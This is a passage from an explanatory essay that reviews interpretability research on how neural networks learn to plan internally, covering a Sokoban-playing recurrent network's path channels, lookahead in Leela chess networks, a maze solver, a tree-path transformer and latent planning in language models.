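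The network also had several ways to learn the task. The standard version had eight heads in its second layer, and when the researchers trained it with only one of them active, every head eventually learned the task, but some took longer than others. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full network. In the toy model, a set of weights that starts at 0.03 takes about a third as long as one that starts at 0.01. A large network contains many possible combinations of parts, so the fastest can form well before an average one would.

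### Strategies that share circuits

A part that is useless for one strategy may be useful for another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found a case of this in a similar two-layer transformer, described in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They used 12,800 classes of characters and gave each class a permanent label, so the network could solve the task in two ways. It could use induction heads to find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, or it could recall the character's label from training, find that label in the sequence and copy it.

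The network learned the matching strategy first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then the memory strategy took over. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, from any time after the induction heads had formed, those versions behaved almost exactly as before. The first layer went from copying information about the previous token to attending to the current one.

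The two strategies therefore shared the second layer, which affected how easily the network learned each one. The network learned the matching strategy more easily when the other strategy also worked. On data that only the matching strategy could solve, training plateaued for a long time, but the network learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of the earlier run and kept that layer fixed.

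But the network in that earlier run had already used matching, which might have shaped its second layer. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that only the memory strategy could solve, and tested its second layer from different points in training. Versions taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training made the matching strategy learnable. Earlier versions did not, and neither did later ones, probably because the later ones had become too specialised.

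This is direct evidence against the third premise for one real mechanism. Training built a second layer that the matching strategy could use, even though only the memory strategy was lowering the loss. A planner's world model or evaluator could arise in the same way if a heuristic needed something similar. But sharing can also prevent a strategy from developing. When the researchers let the memory strategy develop fully and then switched to data that either strategy could solve, the matching strategy never appeared. A network that already had very good heuristics might likewise never learn to plan.

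Like the stones in Muller's bridge, the first layer of the finished network had also become necessary for something that can work without it, the memory strategy. A network with only one layer can learn that strategy, but the two-layer network's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to guessing, when Singh and colleagues cut off the first layer's contribution to the second layer's search for the right label.

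### What an abrupt rise in performance can reveal

In the three-factor toy model, the weights grow throughout training, but the output stays close to zero for most of it. After 50 units of time, each weight has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, but the output is only 0.000008. After 90 units, each weight has reached 0.1 and the output is 0.001. Near the end of the 100 units, the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in about two units. Someone who measured only the output might think that several parts had appeared at once.

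An abrupt rise can also occur when the parts developed at very different times. If a had already reached 1 because it was useful for something else, b and c would still start weak and produce a plateau, though a much shorter one. If two of the weights had already reached 1, the third would grow smoothly with no plateau. A plateau followed by a sharp rise therefore suggests that at least two jointly needed parts were still weak shortly before the rise, but it gives little evidence about when the others developed.

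Even this inference isn't certain. At a single fork, a traveller switches from the worse path to the better one as soon as the estimate passes 1.11, so a smoothly improving evaluator produces a sudden jump in reward. The starting weights also affect the shape of the curve. If all three weights in the toy model start at 0.5, the output reaches half the correct value after about one unit, with hardly any plateau. The parts are still just as dependent on one another, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that each part was useful by itself.

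Researchers can measure the separate functions throughout training, for example in saved copies of a network that plays Sokoban. They can also supply one part from the start, as in the experiments on induction heads, and see whether the delay shrinks. To find out whether a part was useful before the whole mechanism worked, they can disable it in a copy saved before the rise and check whether the loss increases.

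## A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Researchers have studied one planning network closely enough to identify many of the weights it uses to predict, evaluate and select. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Whether a move is good can therefore depend on its consequences many moves later.

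### The puzzle and the network

The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid, with walls around the edge. In the usual scoring, the player gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. A player who finishes in 50 steps without pushing any box off a target scores 4 + 10 − 5 = 9.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The version that most later work examines has three layers, each with 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the level. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours using a small set of weights, called a *kernel*, which is the same for every square. The layers also keep their numbers from one move to the next.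 Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times, making nine layers of computation, and a final stage converts the result into a move.

Nobody gave the network a world model or a search procedure. It learned by reinforcement learning and had two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of the total future reward. Training made a move more likely if the rewards after it were higher than the estimate, and less likely if they were lower. Training also improved the estimate, which directly rewarded the network for evaluating the current position. Nothing in the procedure rewarded it for predicting later positions or scoring them.

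After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of the test levels. ATreeC, a close relative of the tree-building network TreeQN, solved 57%, even though it has separate parts designed for planning. A large network of a type common in image recognition solved 96%. High scores in Sokoban therefore don't require a DRC or prove that a network plans.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They looked for a network that coped with new situations, learned from little data and did better with more time to compute. They asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should not count as one because it worked differently inside. That is a reasonable question about the word "planning", but the irreducibility argument is about what happens inside the network.

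Researchers give the network more time by showing it the same position repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Each repetition is a *thinking step*. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

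The network also often walks in circles before it commits to a push. The same study found that its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers retrained it with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more and circled less, but the total time it spent on the two stayed the same. Each wasted step lowers the reward by 0.1, so the extra computation presumably added more than that.

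### A plan drawn on the map

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC for 250 million steps, with a smaller penalty of 0.01 per step, and looked for plans inside it. They used probes on the network's activations to predict whether the player would later step onto each square, and from which direction. The probes also predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

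They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and falls with both false alarms and misses. For box pushes, a probe on the second layer averages about 0.93 over the five possible answers (four directions and "never"). A similar probe given only what is on the square averages about 0.25. Across the whole board, the probes' answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

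The network seems to store its plan as something like a set of arrows on a map, which show where to push a box but not when, rather than as a list of moves. Even with access to a whole layer, probes trained to predict the network's move two, five or ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given only the board.

The decoded plan became a better prediction of what the network eventually did over five thinking steps, during which the network runs its layers 15 times. In one level, the initial plan sent a box down a corridor that the player also needed. The network soon replaced it with a longer route that kept the corridor open. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

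These probes could have been reading information that the network never used. To check, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to make the network represent the long route as its plan. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to one square on the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

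| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Edits with random patterns of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time for the player. For the box, they succeeded about 31% of the time in the first two layers and 4% in the third. The arrows therefore influence the network's moves.

Results on another set of levels hint that the layers may specialise somewhat. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto that target blocks the way to another box. The network solved none of the 200 levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Editing the plan could also help the network solve them. In the second layer, an arrow that sent the player into the corridor worked well, while an arrow that pushed the box out of the way worked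 no better than a random edit. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the player arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans in the second layer or just after it.

### How the network builds a plan

Probes can show that a plan exists, but not which weights produced it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights directly, in a DRC trained for two billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan. They call these *path channels*. For example, a strong activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. (In some channels a strong negative number carries this meaning, but it is simpler to ignore this here.)

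Suppose a target is two squares down and two squares to the right of a box, with no walls between them. The network first places small positive activations beside the box and beside the target, using kernels that respond to those objects in the picture. The activations beside the box point away from it, and those beside the target point towards it.

Other kernels then extend these fragments one square at a time. If "box right" is active on a square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Another kernel extends the path backwards from the target, to the square the box would have to come from. These *plan extension kernels* mostly extend the path in a straight line. Weaker ones pass activation from one direction's channels to another's, which lets the path turn. The path growing from the box and the path growing from the target eventually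 meet.

Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers to the path channels. These numbers stop a path from continuing through a wall, and the extension kernels also carry them back along the path. A path that reaches a dead end therefore fades from the dead end backwards, and another path can replace it.

In one large test level, a path growing from the target went straight on at a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative activations spread back and weakened the path at the junction. The network then extended the other branch, which joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the negative activations at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall.

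They repeated this edit in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative activation. It prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in channels that hold moves more than about ten steps away, and 48.9% in channels for nearer moves. Negative activations in the channels for nearer moves also help to choose between routes, which may explain the lower figure.

In the example with the target down and to the right, going down first is as good as going right first, and both routes appear at the start. The channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so a small advantage for one direction grows until the other disappears. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. In their example, the network goes down first because its weights happen to favour down over right.

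The network then turns the box's route into moves for the player. To push a box down, the player must stand on the square above it, so a kernel copies the "box down" activations one square up into a "player down" channel. Four more channels pick out the player's next move, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the final stage reads it.

Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, where the winner-takes-all mechanism does not suppress it. After the first push, the later one moves into a short-term channel. Using two channels compensates for the plan not recording when each push happens, at least when only two pushes compete for a square.

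### Disabling and editing the channels

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values a group of channels had stored from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from the current picture and the rest of its memory. This removes any plan stored in those channels, but the network can still compute its next move.

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in the solve rate |
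|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 channels matters most because the groups are the same size, and erasing more channels would do more damage anyway. It is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the long-term plan. But prediction and evaluation both depend on the path channels, so the comparison isn't evidence that the network has a separate part for each.

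The researchers also edited channels in 10,000 situations to make the network choose a different move. This worked 99.7% of the time with the channels that spread the next move across the grid, 86.3% with the box channels, and 53.2% with the player channels. The rate for the player channels is low partly because they affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included situations where the player was pushing one.

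The corresponding figures for probes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. In the 82.5% figure, an edit counted as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked. For a single chosen direction, the figure was 49.3%, in part because the network tended to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. So the network can reject a planned push with bad consequences, even one that a researcher inserted.

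Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues also report the winner-takes-all mechanism in these networks, although in one place they say only that "most" show the typical pattern. They compared the networks' weights and how well their channels predicted moves, but did not repeat the ablations on the four additional networks, so the evidence for what each part does comes mainly from the first network.

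### Prediction and evaluation in the same kernels

The extension kernels are the clearest part of the network's world model. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the negative activations at walls encode that some pushes are impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the situation. They do not claim that the network predicts complete future boards.

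The network also uses the same kernels to evaluate routes. Targets produce positive activation, obstacles produce negative activation, and the kernels spread both along possible routes. The activation on a square therefore represents a planned push and also resembles a score for it, which the network uses to choose between routes. The map of numbers described earlier combined planning and evaluation in much the same way.

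Unlike that map, the path channels don't discount for delay. A longer path does not get a lower activation, even though training penalized the network 0.1 for every step. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because a shorter path connects the box to the target sooner, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the other paths.

The researchers tested this explanation on a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn in its activations. It completed both routes and chose the longer one, which had the higher activation, although the six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it chose the short one. In this test, at least, the network chose the route closer to completion, whatever its total length.

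The path channels don't contain a step cost that a researcher could reduce to make the network prioritize speed less. Changing how fast paths grow would also change how the network predicts. This matters for what goals we can attribute to such networks, as well as for understanding how they work.

The network's estimate of total future reward probably does take length into account. Taufeeque and colleagues think it is based on a count of the active squares in the path channels. But the network computes this estimate from the plan and does not feed it back into the three layers, so the estimate can't determine which route the network chooses.

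An experiment with larger levels also suggests that the same weights both extend paths and abandon bad ones. The network's plans fade over long distances because it trained only on small grids. Multiplying the kernels that update its memory by 1.2 let plans reach further, so the network could solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, where it had previously failed above 15. With a multiplier of 1.4, a plan on a 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, and the network could no longer abandon it. Strengthening the weights that extend a path had made it harder to abandon a bad one. However, the edit also strengthened other kernels, so it does not isolate the effect of the ones that extend paths.

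The network separates its goals from its knowledge in one respect, because the targets are in the picture and the kernels work wherever the targets are. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which their network changes its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. It can respond to a new layout without more training, as the map of numbers could. This would be hard to explain if the network had only stored a good move for each familiar position.

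### Selection is easier to separate

Taufeeque and colleagues disabled the choice between two routes by removing the kernels that connect the "box down" and "box right" channels. Both routes then stayed active, although normally one would have suppressed the other. The network could still represent two good routes but could no longer choose one. Selection is therefore more modular than prediction or evaluation in this network. The next-move channels are also separate from the path channels, and researchers can edit the next-move channels almost perfectly.

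But the separation is incomplete, because the kernels between channels for different directions also let paths turn. Removing them may have disabled some extension along with selection. Both routes in the test level have only one corner, where straight paths from the box and the target can meet, so the test might not have shown the loss of turning. Inhibition acts on a single square and turning acts between neighbouring squares, which suggests that they depend on different weights in the same kernel. Removing those weights separately would be a better test.

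Selection also depends on how quickly the extension kernels complete each route and how strong they make it. If those kernels changed, the same winner-takes-all mechanism would select different routes. Prediction and evaluation share the extension kernels and the path channels, while selection has a partly separate mechanism, so the three functions don't correspond to three separate parts of the network.

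### What appeared when

The finished network contradicts the second premise of the irreducibility argument, that each function has its own component. It does not show how training produced the mechanism, and researchers need copies of the network from earlier in training to find out.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and measured how well the probes could read the plan. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the copy solved when given five thinking steps. At all three layers, copies with more readable plans gained more from the thinking steps. The ability to improve a plan during thinking steps appeared early in training, at about the same stage as the gain in solved levels. The plans also became slightly more readable later in training.

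This is a correlation between things that all improve as a network learns. The probes also had to predict what each copy would do, and an early copy that moves erratically is hard to predict whether or not it has a plan. The finding that plans improve during thinking is stronger evidence, since a copy's general predictability would not cause that. But the probes read complete plans, so they can't show whether prediction came before evaluation or the two appeared together.

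Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the weights in saved copies of their own network. They measured how strongly the short-term channels for each box direction reinforce themselves (s) and how they affect the channels for other directions (c), and combined the two as

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|).

A network with self-reinforcement and mutual inhibition has a positive s and a negative c, so the measure is +1. For the first 10 million steps, both weights were close to zero and the measure was about −1. The measure then rose quickly, reaching +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

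This change is fast partly because of the formula. The measure is +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, even if they are only 0.001 and −0.001. It therefore shows when the weights acquired the right signs, not when they became strong enough to choose between routes. Both kept growing after 19 million steps, to strengths of about 0.5 and 0.2.

The straight extension kernels also connect each direction's channels to themselves, so an increase in s could reflect better extension as well as better selection. Taufeeque and colleagues state that the extension and winner-takes-all kernels emerged in distinct phases, but they report measurements only for self-reinforcement and mutual inhibition. These measurements do not establish which kind of kernel emerged first, or whether either was useful without the other.

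Sokoban seems to offer useful intermediate stages. A network that only activated pushes towards a nearby target could sometimes earn +1 by putting a box on it. Extending those activations by one square would let it handle boxes slightly further away. The levels contain boxes at many distances from their targets, and the network gets a reward for each box it places, so even short paths could earn a reward. None of these stages requires a complete planner, though nobody has shown that training followed this route.

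A smaller network provides some indirect support. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a DRC with one layer, run once per move, solved 89.4% of the ordinary levels and 28.1% of the medium ones, compared with 99.3% and 76.6% for the full network. Six thinking steps raised its score on medium levels to 33.9%. A much weaker version of the design therefore still collects reward and benefits from extra computation, although some of its success may come from heuristics.

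### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim their network proves that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. They cite its internal planning and the values in its path channels, which differ from the training reward because they leave out the step cost. They consider this difference harmless in this case.

Whether the claim is right depends on how strictly one reads the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. The network does develop competing routes and keep the one with the stronger activation, but its objective is less explicit. Targets produce positive activation, which researchers can find and edit, but the network prefers short routes only because they take less time to connect.

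The earlier study of this network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, was more doubtful that the network searches. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. A probe for each plan's value had failed, and the benefit of thinking steps did not match the work a standard search algorithm needed on the same levels. The later discovery of winner-takes-all selection resolves part of this doubt. It may also explain why the probe failed, if the network never computes a separate value for a whole plan.

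It is reasonable to call the network a planner because it predicts the results of pushes, evaluates routes and acts on its choice. Calling it a mesa-optimizer requires accepting an objective that is partly in the activations and partly in the speed of its planning.

### A network shaped like the game

The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban. Its channels have one number for each square of the puzzle, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares in the same way everywhere. Sokoban's rules are also the same everywhere, and a push moves a box to a neighbouring square, so a few weights in a kernel are enough to represent a push in one direction across the whole board. A network without this structure might have to learn the same rule separately for many positions, which could make it much harder for training to produce a planner in small steps.

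Guez and colleagues found that a similar recurrent network without the grid structure solved 74% of levels after a billion steps, 25 percentage points fewer than the DRC. The gap is consistent with the grid making the task easier, but it doesn't show whether the weaker network planned less or just worse.

The account of the DRC also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also could not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why slightly changing an obstacle or moving the player by one square sometimes changes its plan. Most individual extension kernels differ somewhat from the ideal pattern, although they look simple when averaged together.

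Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a few other networks, including one that plays a simplified Pac-Man. But they consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other designs, such as transformers, may learn a different algorithm.

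## Evidence from chess networks, maze solvers and language models

The Sokoban network's grid and repeated kernels match its puzzle closely, so it may be a special case. Researchers have since looked for planning in transformers that play chess, search graphs or write text, and in an image-style network that solves mazes. They have usually found predictions of the future that affect the output. They have less evidence that these networks evaluate alternatives, and have rarely studied how the mechanisms formed.

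### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what it stores at each one.

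Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the activations on h4 affect the network's choice of the first move, the network may be looking ahead.

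For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly so that the network preferred a different move. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into a run on the original. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands had an average effect large enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct move to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle would lower it only to about 37%.

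One attention head in layer 12 often copies this information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network makes its decision. In more than 10% of the puzzles, cutting this single connection had an effect at least as large as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%.

Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. This had an effect of at least the same size in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The matching heads therefore seem to help predict what the piece could do from its new square. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

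This is strong evidence of prediction, but representing a future move doesn't require evaluating alternatives. A player who has memorised a winning sequence knows the third move without considering any others. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines of play, and they chose puzzles where lookahead was especially likely. But the third move decoded by the probe is good, not just legal, so some evaluation has probably happened by the time the network represents it. Prediction and evaluation may therefore be blended here too, although the researchers did not try to separate them.

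The study examined only the finished network, but it suggests one way lookahead could have begun. Jenner and colleagues think the piece-movement heads probably also serve simpler purposes. A head that finds the squares a knight attacks helps the network judge the current position, and later in training the network could use the same head to judge possible future positions.

The network's training also helps explain why it might learn to look ahead. It learned to match the results of tree searches that used an earlier network, so its targets already reflected planning. Any change that brought its output closer to those targets lowered the loss, whether the change improved a heuristic or a prediction.

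### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes identified the seventh move's square with low accuracy, but still more often than probes on an untrained network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move's square, and it responded to similar patterns of moves at different points in a line. The network therefore seems to reuse some components at different look-ahead depths. These components are also specialised, since that head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines.

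Cruz then used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each leading to a different third move. The network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line.

This is some evidence that the network evaluates both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them internally, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the rest. The network could score each move separately and compare the scores only at its final stage. That would still be planning if each score depended on predicted consequences.

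In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network scores moves largely separately. They broke its activations into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For each of the two moves the network gave the highest probability, they found the 100 features that most influenced that probability. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets.

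| Positions | Average overlap | Approximate number shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Network strongly prefers one move | 1.6% | 3 |
| All positions | 7.1% | 13 |
| Network is undecided | 8.4% | 15 |
| Both moves use the same piece | 13.7% | 24 |

Disabling features for one move also affected other features for that move much more than features for the rival move. This network is therefore modular in a sense, but it is divided by candidate move rather than by function. Some features also appear to predict and evaluate at once. One is active on squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate, which is both a prediction about a move and a reason to play it.

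In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, and the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%. Lin and colleagues copied the activation of the "enemy rook defends this square" feature onto h7. This weakened or removed several features for attacks on that square, and the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. Changing the network's information about how Black could respond therefore changed the move's probability in the right direction. The example is detailed, but it covers only one position, and the mate takes a single move.

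### When another preference overrides lookahead

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read the top-ranked move after each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that lookahead still worked in them. Probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the connection in layer 12 still lowered the probability of the correct first move.

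The later layers tended to favor safer moves, but the correct moves were often sacrifices. When the researchers weakened this bias by editing the activations, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training procedure would not have required the bias in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that generates the training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average.

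These results show that a network can use selection without planning. The network's final stage turns scores into a move, whether the scores come from lookahead or from a general preference for safety. A network with only heuristics needs the same stage, so training can favor it before the network can plan. The third premise of the irreducibility argument, that no component is useful without the other two, is therefore false for selection in any network that chooses its moves by scoring them.

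The network has another output that estimates who will win from the current position. The researchers used it to evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the network's chosen move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move as better. So the network could compare the two moves when shown the resulting positions, but did not make full use of that ability when choosing a move. Training improves this estimate directly from the results of games, so an evaluator can develop before the network uses it to plan.

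### A maze solver with a movable goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

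Researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in one middle layer of a maze-solving network track where the cheese is. In one test, they replaced the activations of these channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one channel, often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze.

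The network's representation of the goal's location is therefore partly separable from the machinery for reaching it. But moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The study did not test for predictions of future positions or scores for different routes, so the network may not plan at all. Straight-line distance also helped to predict whether the network would go to the cheese, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This looks more like a heuristic that responds to nearby cheese than a comparison of routes. The study did not show how the channels formed.

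### Working backwards from a goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, by Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), gives a much fuller account of a simpler network. The network finds a path through a tree, a branching diagram with one starting point, called the root. Its input lists the connections in a random tree of 16 points, then a goal and the root, and it outputs the path one point at a time. It has six layers and solved 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

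Suppose the path is A, B, C, D, and D is the goal. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection, so that the position of D also records that C leads to D. The second layer uses this to get from D to C, and the third gets from C to B, which is the first step from A. Each layer after the first can climb one level, so the network can climb up to five levels in this way.

When the goal is further away, the network starts climbing from several points at once and joins the pieces of path it finds. In hard cases, it also uses a heuristic that favours next points that are not dead ends.

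This is an extreme case of blending. The climb serves as a world model because it uses the layout of the tree, and as an evaluator because it reaches only points from which the network can get to the goal. The last point before the current position is the next step, so little selection is needed. But the goal is a separate part of the input, and the network can handle a new one without more training.

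The task also offers useful intermediate stages. The last step of a path is the goal itself, the step before that is the point one level above the goal, and so on. A network that could climb only one level would get some steps right, and it would get more right with each further level it could climb. Brinkmann and colleagues do not trace whether training followed this order. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses training on a similar task, but there the network writes out its intermediate steps, so it doesn't have to plan internally.

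### Learning single steps before lookahead

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used star-shaped graphs to track how lookahead developed during training. In these graphs, several arms of equal length extend from a centre, and the network has to output the path from the centre to the end of one arm. A standard language model writes the path from left to right, so it has to choose the correct arm first and then only has to follow the connections.

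The researchers compared this left-to-right model with a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and can fill them in any order. The diffusion model learned to start at the goal and work backwards. Every step then had only one possible answer, so the model never had to choose between arms. As the graphs grew, the left-to-right model needed far more training examples than the diffusion model. The difference disappeared when the researchers made both models predict only the first step, or let both work backwards.

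The diffusion model's accuracy rose in a single jump. The left-to-right model improved at the same point, plateaued for a long time and then jumped again. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the left-to-right model first learned to follow single connections and later used this ability to look ahead. This contradicts the third premise, because following connections is part of a world model and was already useful for most of the path.

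But the long plateau also supports part of the irreducibility argument. The goal is always at the end of an arm, and all arms in a training run have the same length, so looking part of the way along an arm usually doesn't help the model choose the right one. Similarly, nine steps of lookahead are useless when every reward is ten steps away. Gradient descent still found the solution, but only after many more examples.

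The left-to-right model also learned to plan much faster when the loss included its predictions of the graph description as well as the path. Ordinary language models get a lot of this kind of extra training, because they learn to predict all of their training text.

### Words that depend on later words

Language models can plan by writing out their reasoning, but the irreducibility argument concerns planning in their internal computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for internal planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or idea later, and that representation must also influence the text leading up to that word or idea.

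For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" should write "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found that the more successful ones have features for the coming word that cause them to choose "an". Models with 4 to 8 billion weights were less successful but had the beginnings of this mechanism.

Even a vague guess about the next noun helps a model predict the article before it, because the writer of the training text already knew which noun would follow. Suppose half the nouns in a context take "an" and half take "a". A model with no idea which noun is coming has an average loss of 0.69 on the article. If it can guess which kind of noun is coming 60% of the time, and its confidence matches its accuracy, the loss falls to 0.67. At 80%, it falls to 0.50. The model doesn't have to choose a noun or compare several futures to get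 this benefit.

Rhyming requires looking further ahead, because the model has to choose words that lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning for rhymes even in the smallest models tested, although the planning was weaker there. Adding the average difference between two sets of activations could also change the planned rhyme.

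*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for the second rhyming word before the model had started the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, probes at the line break were more accurate than probes at the first word of the new line. The largest gap grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion weights to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. This result is hard to interpret by itself because the line break comes just after the word that sets the rhyme, so the activations there could encode the sound of that word without containing a plan.

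How far ahead a model plans depends on its task as well as its size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from an artificial grammar computed information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find long paths computed information about much later ones.

Together, these studies show that a word the model expects to write later can influence the words before it. They provide less evidence that a model considers several possible endings and evaluates what each would lead to. The gradual increase with model size suggests that this kind of lookahead can exist in weak forms, but the evidence comes from finished models of different sizes, not from stages in the training of one model.

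### Lookahead as a by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons a model might contain information about later words, called *pre-caching* and *breadcrumbs*. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help predict later words, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something to predict the next word, and it happens to help with later words too. For example, working out that a sentence is about money helps predict the next word and also several words after it.

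Pre-caching is possible because a transformer can reuse its earlier activations at later positions. An error at a later word can therefore change the weights that produced those activations. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect with *myopic* training, where the error at each position trains only the computation at that position. If a model trained this way does much worse, pre-caching must matter.

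The first experiment used an artificial task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position the model receives a random number x. The correct output is usually x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A small model does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it, although the sine doesn't help with the current output.

| p | Loss with myopic training | Loss with ordinary training |
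|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
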